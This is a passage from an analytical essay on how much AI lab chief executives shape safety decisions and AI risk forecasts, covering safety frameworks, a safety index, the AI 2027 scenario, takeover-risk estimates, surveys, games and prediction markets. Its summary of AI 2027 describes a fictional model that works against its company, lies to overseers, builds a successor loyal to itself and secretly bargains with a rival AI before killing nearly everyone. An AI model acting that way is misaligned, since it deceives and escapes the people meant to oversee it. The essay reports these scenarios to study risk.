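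- Neither essay discusses competitors or revenue, yet each describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like the author's.

Barkett argues that competitors have every reason to sound different, so the similarity must come at least partly from the position they share. This is plausible, and Barkett acknowledges that imitation or market pressure may explain some of it. But two essays aren't enough to tell whether the similarity comes from a shared position or a shared past. Amodei spent years at OpenAI with Altman, where both of them bet on scaling, and they might have written much the same things even if one of them had become a professor. A company's written commitments are also better evidence of how it behaves under pressure than essays, which bind it to little.

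The main labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

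Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect since July 8, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says Anthropic cannot commit to following them alone. The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which are those that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that seem to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

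If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it instead had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

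Neither promise covers the situation that worries most people, in which several labs are closely matched and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and in November it announced a six-week delay that the policy did not require. The February revision also introduced published risk reports, and an April update gave the company's trust the power to approve the outside experts who review them, but Anthropic no longer makes the promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice.

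The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg disagree about a great deal, so their companies' shared retreat from this kind of promise is the best available evidence that competition determines what labs do.

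Military work followed a similar course. The Future of Life Institute reports that the same four companies once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Amodei kept two limits and fought the Pentagon over them, but such limits give a leader only partial control. When reporters asked him about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted he did not know how the system had been used.

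Particular people can be responsible for similarities between labs. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025. According to GovAI, these frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's choice in 2023 may therefore have become part of everyone else's circumstances. The idea came largely from the outside evaluator now called METR, so Amodei does not deserve all the credit.

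The retreat is harder to trace to one company. A reviewer for the index blamed Anthropic for undermining "safety frameworks across the board", but OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### What the labs do differently

Amodei argues that whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He has an interest in saying so, since Anthropic would have little reason to exist if it made no difference who built AI. His argument is compatible with the company's reason for dropping its promise to pause, because the choices of all the developers together could determine the risk even if no single developer could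 change it much.

The index is a rough measure of how far those choices differ. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence, which runs up to June 3, came from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows the overall scores for six companies and their grades in four of the areas.

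| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |

The French company Mistral came last with 0.33, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored just under 0.9.

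These differences are large, and some concern whether a lab does something at all. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, no test data on whether its models can do AI research, and no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have all three in some form. The companies differ much less on preventing loss of control. None scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

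The index partly measures how much a company publishes. Its organisers can't check most of what companies tell them, and they have almost no information about matters such as how well a lab protects its weights. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. xAI did not return the survey this time, so it may look worse than it is. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and Musk once gave it $10 million. His lab still got an F, so the donation does not seem to have helped its grade much.

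The most useful findings for judging executives' influence concern who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. A framework that leaves the final decision to executives restrains a lab only as far as they want it to. Two labs with nearly identical frameworks could therefore behave quite differently in a crisis, and readers of the frameworks could not predict the difference.

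### From a gap between companies to an executive effect

Anthropic scored 2.01 points higher than xAI, but this difference doesn't show that xAI would gain two points if Amodei ran it, or even that it would gain much if Musk left.

The companies differ in many ways besides their leaders. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and would object if the company stopped testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, whose lawyers ask about safety before signing a contract. xAI's chatbot Grok developed on a social network where some users wanted a model with fewer restrictions. xAI also has more reason to skip tests because it is behind its competitors, as Musk told Cursor's staff. Chinese regulations rely less on companies publishing their own policies, which lowers DeepSeek's score in an index based largely on such policies.

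The founders created some of these differences. Amodei and his colleagues hired the people who worry about AI and wrote the rules that those people now defend. But most of the staff and rules would still be there the day after he resigned, and the executive effect includes only what would change. Nobody has real numbers for this, so the following are invented. Suppose that customers, money and competitive position account for 1.0 of the two points between Anthropic and xAI, staff and rules from earlier decisions account for 0.7, and the present leaders account for 0.3. The founders' beliefs would then have mattered a great deal over the companies' history, but replacing either founder now would change little.

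The research on managers can't provide estimates of AI executives' personal influence either. Bertrand and Schoar point out that when a manager never leaves a company, no calculation can separate the manager's influence from the company's. Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004, and Amodei and Liang have each run their lab since it began. Mustafa Suleyman has moved from DeepMind to his own company, Inflection, and then to Microsoft, but one person's career is too little data for a general estimate.

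Changes over time are a little more informative. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout. Meta had published a fuller framework and tested its models more, while xAI had merged with SpaceX and not answered the survey. Either leader may also have changed his mind about safety, but a ranking that can change this much under one leader is a poor guide to what a different leader would do.

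Google will provide a better test. The latest edition's evidence ended two months before Hassabis stepped down, so the next edition's grade should reflect Google DeepMind under Kavukcuoglu. A different grade would prove little, because Google chose the new leader while trying to fix its delays. But if the grade stays the same, forecasters should lower their estimate of how much the person matters, because Fee and colleagues found unusually large changes after departures that, like this one, were tied to a company's own situation.

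### The argument that researchers matter more

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that people who care about the future of AI should focus less on chief executives and more on the staff who build it, mainly because top researchers are scarce. An AI technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but labs still can't easily replace their best researchers, so lab leaders have to listen to them. Researchers also make many small decisions that never reach the chief executive, such as how to run a test or which problem to work on first.

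The essay's best example is the staff who brought Altman back in 2023. The essay suggests that researchers may care more about the risks than their bosses do and be more willing to make sacrifices, but these employees overruled the directors who were trying to restrain Altman.

The essay concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, that leaders control the budgets, and that people who resign in protest are replaced, often by others with similar ideas. These points matter more now than when the essay appeared, early in the second Trump administration. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and a walkout does less harm to a lab that can use its own models for research. A few hundred people may still be indispensable, but their bargaining power is probably shrinking. If so, chief executives are gaining discretion, and their beliefs will matter more in 2028 than they did in 2023.

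For now, the researchers' influence is a reason to expect executives to have less effect. If a lab's staff would insist on a certain amount of testing under any chief executive, the chief executive's opinion about testing makes little difference. A chief executive can change the staff, but this takes years unless he buys a new team, as Zuckerberg did in 2025.

### A starting assumption for forecasters

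Before learning anything about a particular leader, a forecaster could reasonably assume that the leader accounts for 5% to 25% of the variation in how frontier labs handle safety. A sensible default is 10% for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where someone can dismiss the chief executive, and 20% for Meta and SpaceX, where no one can.

The lower end is based on large companies, where managers in Bertrand and Schoar's study added about four percentage points, though critics suspect the true figure is lower. The figure for AI labs should be somewhat higher, because they are growing fast, depend on skilled people and work on something nobody fully understands, all of which seem to make leaders matter more. The upper end is about double the 11 points that managers added for acquisitions, to allow for leaders who face as little opposition as an autocrat. The doubling is a judgement that no study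 of AI labs directly supports. But a figure far above 25% would be hard to reconcile with the fact that four companies with very different leaders abandoned the same kind of promise.

Leaders can account for a small share of the variance in labs' scores and still move those scores noticeably, because variance is measured in squared units. The overall scores of the five American labs in the index have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If leaders account for 10% of the variance, a typical leader moves a lab's score up or down by √0.10 × 0.8, or about 0.25 points. That is two-thirds of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI and an eighth of the gap between Anthropic and xAI. If leaders account for 25%, a typical leader moves the score by about 0.4 points. An insider promoted to replace a leader would usually differ less from that leader than two randomly chosen leaders differ from each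 other.

The range applies to a lab's actions, not to the chance of a catastrophe, which changes less if competitors make up for whatever one lab holds back. Forecasters should also choose a figure within the range based on the decision they are forecasting. Even at Meta, 5% is more realistic for a long pause, because that needs the consent of staff, investors and probably rivals. But 25% may be too low for publishing the weights of a frontier model, which Zuckerberg could order by himself and nobody could undo.

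## How current AI risk forecasts treat executives

If leaders account for even a tenth of the variation in how labs handle safety, a forecast of AI risk should change at least slightly when a lab changes its leader. Yet readers cannot use any of the best-known forecasts to work out whether Google made a catastrophe more or less likely by replacing Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu. Most of these forecasts do represent the people in charge, as a committee in a story, a level of political will or a team in a game.

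### Scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an American company they invented to avoid singling out a real one. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

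Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings.

- In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. An enlarged alignment team catches copies of Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain then builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.
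- In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to the company. The successor makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AI that results from this bargain kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The committee votes six to four, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. This makes individual decision-makers look very important, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't say how many of the ten members are executives or how each member votes. A forecaster therefore can't use the story to work out what a more cautious chief executive would have changed. The co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, and then looked for a way that humans could keep control from the same starting point, so the narrow vote doesn't mean they thought both endings were about equally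 likely.

AI 2027 makes some assumptions about executives' discretion. In the scenario, only about 250 people, including ten executives and 50 officials, know in early 2027 what OpenBrain's best model can do. The president's administration is practically the only body that can still stop the company, since Congress and the courts are too slow or know too little. Later, the White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but backs off when employees protest, much as OpenAI's staff protected Altman in 2023.

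In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, slowing down also depends on other companies' executives. The president shuts down five competitors' AGI projects and transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This works only because the competitors' leaders agree not to sue in return for joining the group in charge. AI 2027 describes this group as full of "people with big egos" who increasingly realise how much power they have. The slowdown makes an AI takeover less likely, but it gives a few people the means to seize power.

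AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one of the main assumptions of its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, by giving OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. A vote to slow down at one company would then have much less effect, because either competitor could take the lead within weeks. The least careful of the three companies' leaders might have the most influence on the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse.

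In AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), governments make the decision. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen said development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

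Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo expects a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. Suppose the risk without a deal is 50%. The overall risk is then about 48% if the chance of a deal is 5%, and 43% if it is 20%. On these numbers, a president who made the deal four times as likely would lower the total risk by about five percentage points.

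Executives would have much less discretion under this plan. Labs would have to publish how they train their models, and no company could start a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement, whatever its leader believed. Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps a government could take first, such as requiring labs to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Zuckerberg has called for something similar, and a law would bind his company whether or not he meant it.

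The plan still needs a president who wants it, and executives could lobby for or against it. One reader of the announcement objected that the authors had left out the possibility of a US government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover would be popular with voters who dislike AI companies, and it would replace today's executives with people whose beliefs nobody has studied.

### Estimates that depend on willingness to act

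Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closest to estimating how much the willingness of people in charge matters. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with different levels of political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most political will, and at 75% under Plan E, which has the least.

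| Plan | Who has to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments together | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Next to none |

The gap of 68 percentage points does not measure how much executives matter, because Plans A and B depend on governments, and a chief executive can only encourage or obstruct those plans. An executive's own choices mostly affect whether a company ends up in Plan C, D or E. Greenblatt thinks that people who want to reduce the risk should mainly work on Plans C and D, which makes company leaders and staff central to his argument.

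Even Plan C requires the company to have a lead over its rivals, as well as a willing chief executive. If two labs are level, even a very cautious chief executive can't stop for nine months without falling behind. Plan C therefore depends partly on the company's position in the race, which the next chief executive would inherit.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also seem to disagree about how much a few months would achieve. Kokotajlo thinks they probably aren't enough to solve alignment, because a model could hide its faults until it was too late and researchers might have to restart several training runs. If he is right, a leader who spends the whole lead on safety may achieve fairly little without help from governments. But the same leader could make an enormous difference if a few months are enough to get AI systems that can be trusted with the rest of the work. How much an executive's beliefs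 matter therefore depends partly on an unanswered technical question about alignment.

Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgments. Each describes a whole situation, so the difference between two of them may reflect more than political will. Governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening accident, for instance, and a world that had seen one would differ from today's in other ways. The figures cover only takeover by AI and leave out the risk that a company's leaders seize power.

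### Surveys

Surveys of AI risk mostly cover how likely a catastrophe is or what would cause it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on risk. The experts fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool, think the dangers are overstated and tend to want AGI sooner. Others see it as an agent that may resist control.

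Field asked respondents to rate nine statements on topics such as how far away AGI is and whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. None of the statements is about who runs the labs. He drew them from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts, part of a series that the researcher Vael Gates began in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Experts discussing AI risk at that time apparently had little to say about chief executives.

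One of the statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", does assume that executives would choose to turn them off, and 35% of respondents agreed with it. Field uses it to measure beliefs about technology, but an executive at a frontier lab who turned a system off might lose billions of dollars and a lead over a competitor. An expert could be certain that the off switch works and still doubt that Musk or Altman would press it in time, and the survey has no way to record that doubt. One respondent did write in a free-text answer that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

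Field's results are rough, because only about 10% of the people he emailed replied and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship. His survey also had no question about executives, so a larger sample alone would not show how respondents viewed them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger and more systematic. It has more than 300 experts, 60 forecasters with good track records and 1,400 members of the public. The institute began surveying them in June 2025. Its first three rounds covered AI progress, science and social effects, and the nine further topics it announced include AI safety and security but not the leadership of the labs.

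Executives appear in the institute's first results as competing forecasters. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The executives may have been more accurate about the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. AI did so in November 2026, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

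It is odd to compare executives and panelists as if both were outside observers, because when Amodei predicts how capable AI will be in two years, he is partly describing what he plans to build. An economist on the panel who disagrees with him is predicting, among other things, whether he will succeed.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) prompted 241 language models from 33 developers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median estimate was 5%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

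The models' agreement is poor evidence that the risk is 10%. They were trained on much of the same text, including earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The labs' training choices probably affect the answers too. An executive could therefore influence such a forecast by approving how a model should talk about AI risk, without changing the risk itself.

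Kauk asked each model to pick one main cause, without mentioning who leads the labs. The main cause was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and failures inside organisations in only 1%. This last category included companies with a weak safety culture or leaders who suppress internal warnings. The 1% figure may understate how much executives matter, because a disaster can fit several categories and a model could choose only one. For example, if a chief executive ignores a warning and releases a model that then escapes human control, the disaster fits at least two of the categories.

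### Games and simulations

Organisers of a role-playing game can give the same role to different people and see what changes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Three facilitators ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, for groups that included students, think tanks and AI company staff. Several patterns recurred with different players.

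- The companies raced. They told governments that safety was important and often neglected it themselves until the end.
- No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, though the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.
- In the few games where players agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly, someone usually broke the agreement.
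- Governments mostly reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one.
- In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. This often helped but did not guarantee a good ending.

These results suggest that an executive's position matters more than their beliefs. Many of the players already worried about AI, and five of the sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where that concern is common. If such players still race when put in charge of a company, a real lab might also race under a chief executive who worries about AI.

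But the game also gives players reasons to race that real executives don't have. Each team has its own conditions for winning, the session ends after a few hours, and a roll of the dice often determines whether the AI is safe. Players also face no real harm if their gamble fails. Real labs have shown some restraint, such as Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in September, though with less advanced systems than those in the game.

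The choice of player did seem to matter for the role of US president. When an election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, trust and agreements usually suffered, and the extent of the damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators take this as a sign of how uncertain the effects of a real change of president would be. The variation could also come from players portraying the role poorly, since the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from one party's president to the other's.

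The facilitators acknowledge that they helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory. The games show what many different people did in similar circumstances, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of executives' beliefs because the facilitators did not compare teams led by worried players with teams led by unworried ones.

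Some patterns from the paper's games have since appeared in reality. In the games, the American government often pressed technology companies to develop autonomous weapons. Companies sometimes refused, and in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favourable policies. The paper came out before the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began.

*Wargames* (Johnson, Saatchi, Maas and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead of human players to simulate the five days of OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Its developers work with Fable Studio, which sells AI tools for making television shows. Each character, such as Altman, Mira Murati or Helen Toner, was a language model with a personality and a goal, either to control OpenAI or to end the five days in the best possible position. Another language model picked the winner. Altman returned in 4 of 20 runs, which the developers took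 to show how unlikely his real return had been.

Altman returned in 4 of the 20 runs, which measures how often a particular set of models and instructions produces that outcome, not his actual chance of returning. With different instructions, the number might have been 2 or 15. Twenty runs are also too few to measure the simulation's own rate precisely, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 6% to 44%.

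The setup also differed from the real crisis in ways that probably affected the result. It included only the leading figures as characters, though the real outcome depended heavily on the rest of the staff. Every character wanted power or a good position, but the real directors also had to consider OpenAI's mission. The developers admit that their models track time poorly and start to make things up in long simulations. The developers also misdate the crisis twice, as November 2024 and September 2023.

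The models' training data may also have included the outcome, since Altman's return was worldwide news. A fairer test would use crises that were not in the training data and check whether the models predicted the outcomes correctly more often than a simple guess would.

Johnson and colleagues ran their simulation only with Altman as chief executive. A simulation of this kind could still be useful for studying executives if researchers changed only one character at a time. They could run the crisis a few hundred times each with Altman and a more cautious chief executive, keeping the board, staff and investors the same. The difference in outcomes would estimate the effect of changing the chief executive, although it would still describe language models rather than people.

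## How to put executives into a forecast, with a worked example

To include executives in a forecast of AI risk, a forecaster has to decide who might be in charge when it matters, how likely each person is to be in charge, and how dangerous AI would be under each. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to choose sensible numbers. The numbers below are invented to show the method, except where a source is named.

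### Three kinds of leader

Suppose one lab, the "decisive lab", will build the AI system that determines whether there is a catastrophe. The person running the lab could be careful, ordinary or reckless.

| Leader | Chance of heading the decisive lab | Risk of catastrophe | Chance × risk | Gap from the average risk | Chance × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.4 | 10% | 4% | −0.14 | 0.00784 |
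| Ordinary | 0.4 | 25% | 10% | +0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Reckless | 0.2 | 50% | 10% | +0.26 | 0.01352 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 24% | | 0.0214 |

The overall risk is 24%, a weighted average of the kind statisticians call a mixture. Publishing the parts as well as the total lets readers substitute their own estimates of who will be in charge. If any of several labs could cause the catastrophe alone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the first column should describe the least careful of their leaders.

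The last column adds up to 0.0214. This is the between-leader variance, the part of the forecast's uncertainty that comes from not knowing who will decide and what that person believes. Its square root is about 0.15, so a typical leader moves the risk up or down by about 15 percentage points.

Whether 0.0214 is large depends on the variance of the outcome. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. Here it is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.1824. Not knowing the leader accounts for 0.0214/0.1824 of this, or about 12%.

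The leader's identity explains only this much of the variance, even though the reckless leader is five times as dangerous as the careful one, because someone who knew which leader would get the job would still not know whether a catastrophe would happen. Even under the reckless leader, the chance of one is 50%. The leader's identity could explain all of the variance only if some leaders were certain to cause a catastrophe and the others were certain not to.

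Smoking works the same way. If 15% of people smoke, and lung cancer kills 15% of smokers and 1% of everyone else, smoking explains only about 8% of the variance in who dies of lung cancer. Yet smoking causes about two-thirds of those deaths, so quitting is still worthwhile. Similarly, a board that appoints the careful leader instead of the reckless one cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. A board choosing a chief executive should look at that 40-point reduction, because the 12% measures how well an observer can predict the outcome.

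### Allowing for circumstances

Risks of 10%, 25% and 50% might describe three labs as they are, with their staff, customers and competitors. They exaggerate the effect of the leaders, because circumstances also drive what labs do, as the research on managers suggests. A forecaster can correct for this by shrinking each gap from the average:

new risk = 24% + k × (old risk − 24%)

With k = 0.3, the careful leader's risk becomes 19.8%, the ordinary leader's 24.3% and the reckless leader's 31.8%. The average stays at 24%. The variance in risk across leaders falls to k², or 9%, of its original value, so the leader's identity explains only about 1% of the variance in the outcome.

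I set k to 0.3 because I assumed at the start that leaders account for about 10% of the variance in how labs handle safety, which shrinks the gap to √0.10, or about 0.32, of its original size. For Meta and SpaceX, where the assumed share was 20%, k would be about 0.45 and the risk under the reckless leader about 36%. Both values of k may be too high for a forecast of catastrophe, because rivals can undo part of what one lab does.

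A forecaster who knows only how a leader's company behaves should shrink the gap to 10% of its size instead of 30%, because most companies that behave unusually do so mainly for reasons other than their leader. The 30% figure describes how much leaders typically differ, and using it for a particular leader requires some evidence about that person.

Even after shrinkage, an appointment that makes the careful leader ten percentage points more likely to head the decisive lab, and the reckless one ten points less likely, lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. If catastrophe means everyone dying, that saves about 100 million lives on average.

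Even 1% is a respectable score for a single question about AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, measured how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about human extinction from AI by 2100 each of a set of questions would resolve. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. The top five of the popular questions taken from forecasting sites scored between 0.13% and 0.28%. The study's measure uses entropy instead of variance, and by that measure the leader's type in the example scores about 10% before shrinkage and 0.9% after. The comparison is rough, since only eight forecasters rated the questions and they spent at most a minute on each. But it suggests that forecasters should ask about leaders and expect other questions to be more informative.

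### Who will still be in the job

The person who runs a lab today may have left by the decisive moment. If a leader has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance of staying for three years is 0.9³, or 73%. If departures are independent, the chance that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all stay for three years is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%.

The real rate at large companies is slightly higher. According to PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026), 10% to 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new chief executive each year from 2016 to 2025. Geelen and Hajda (2026) put the rate for large American corporations at about 12%, and Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* found 11% among more than 3,600 companies worldwide. At 12% a year, one leader has a 68% chance of staying three years, and the chance that all five stay is 15%.

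The average rate at which CEOs leave large companies doesn't fit every lab. It includes many retirements, and Altman and Amodei are in their early forties. A forecaster might give Musk and Zuckerberg a 4% chance of leaving each year because they can't be dismissed, Amodei and Pichai 12%, and Altman 20% because his board has dismissed him once already. The chances of staying three years are then 88% each for Musk and Zuckerberg, 68% each for Amodei and Pichai, 51% for Altman, and 19% for all five together.

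The departures are probably not independent either. A stock market crash, a government takeover or a serious accident could remove several leaders at once. Even in ordinary times, departure rates at many companies rise and fall together. *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* reports that the rate in the S&P 500 was 10% in 2024 and on course for 13% in 2025. If so, treating the leaders as independent understates both the chance that all of them stay and the chance that many leave. For example, if the next three years are equally likely to be all calm, with 5% of leaders leaving each year, or all turbulent, with 19% leaving each year, the average is still 12%, but the chance that all five stay rises from 15% to 25%, and the chance that at least three leave rises from 19% to 23%.

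Turnover also matters more the further off the decisive moment is. At 12% turnover a year, a leader has a 77% chance of lasting two years but only a 46% chance of lasting six. In early June 2026, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, a page on the volunteer forecasting site Metaculus, showed an estimate of December 2032 for the arrival of AGI. Someone who believes that date should spend less time studying Altman and Amodei than someone who expects AGI in 2028.

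### Forecasts of the leading lab and of departures

Metaculus also showed a forecast of who will develop the first AGI, with Alphabet at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4% and OpenAI at 21.6%. The first lab to build AGI may not be the decisive one, but this is the closest public forecast. Multiplying the Alphabet and Anthropic figures by the chance that each company's current leader stays for three years gives about 23% for Pichai and 18% for Amodei, so even the best-placed chief executive will probably not be the one who decides.

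The lab forecast can change faster than the labs' leadership. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), Anthropic's probability rose eight points from 18.2% in less than a year. Amodei was in charge throughout, so his estimated chance of running the decisive lab increased by almost half.

Betting sites also offer contracts on the leading lab, but these cover much shorter periods. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket traders bet on which company will have the best model at the end of a month, while Kalshi traders bet on which model will be on top. A Kalshi trader who bets on one Claude model can therefore lose even if another Claude model wins. Adding up the Kalshi prices for the listed Claude models does not give Anthropic's chance of leading, because an unlisted Claude model could come first.

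People can also bet on whether Altman will leave. In June 2026, Polymarket gave a 14.5% chance that he would be out before 2027, according to Accrue's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027*. Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?* shows Kalshi at 16%. With about half a year left, both prices imply an annual departure rate above 25%, at least twice the average for large companies. But traders had put only $86,000 into the Polymarket contract, so a few people could have set its price.

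Neither contract measures what a risk forecaster needs. Polymarket's contract pays out when the company announces a departure, even one that takes effect much later. Kalshi's pays out if the chief executive changes, even if the replacement is interim. Both would have paid out on Altman's brief dismissal in 2023.

Events at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, show how little traders may know about what a board will do. In November 2026 the company began investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Grigera Naón (2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*) reported on November 9 that Polymarket traders gave a 16% chance that his departure would be announced by the end of the year. Three days later Nvidia had an interim chief executive, and the favourite on Kalshi for the permanent job was an insider, Ian Buck, at 37% (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Betting markets see a longtime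 Nvidia insider as the favorite*). On the evening of November 22, Polymarket traders gave Huang an 11% chance of being the next chief executive, and the board reinstated him the next morning (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*).

These misses do not prove that the prices were wrong, since events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six, and journalists write about the surprises. But traders can use polls to forecast elections, and they have no similar source for what a dozen directors are saying in private.

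Prices for later dates look even less reliable. On November 9, Kalshi's traders gave Huang a 33% chance of leaving before July 2027, 52% before January 2028 and 54% before January 2029. These prices implied a 28% chance that he would leave in the second half of 2027 if he was still in the job at the start of July, but only a 4% chance that he would leave in all of 2028 if he was still there at the start of that year. The most plausible explanation for the drop is that few people trade on 2028.

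### Conditional questions about leaders

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else is true, such as that a particular person runs the leading lab. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such forecasts to judge chief executives. Traders would bet on a company's share price on the assumption that its chief executive steps down. If that price is consistently and significantly higher than the ordinary share price, the chief executive should step down.

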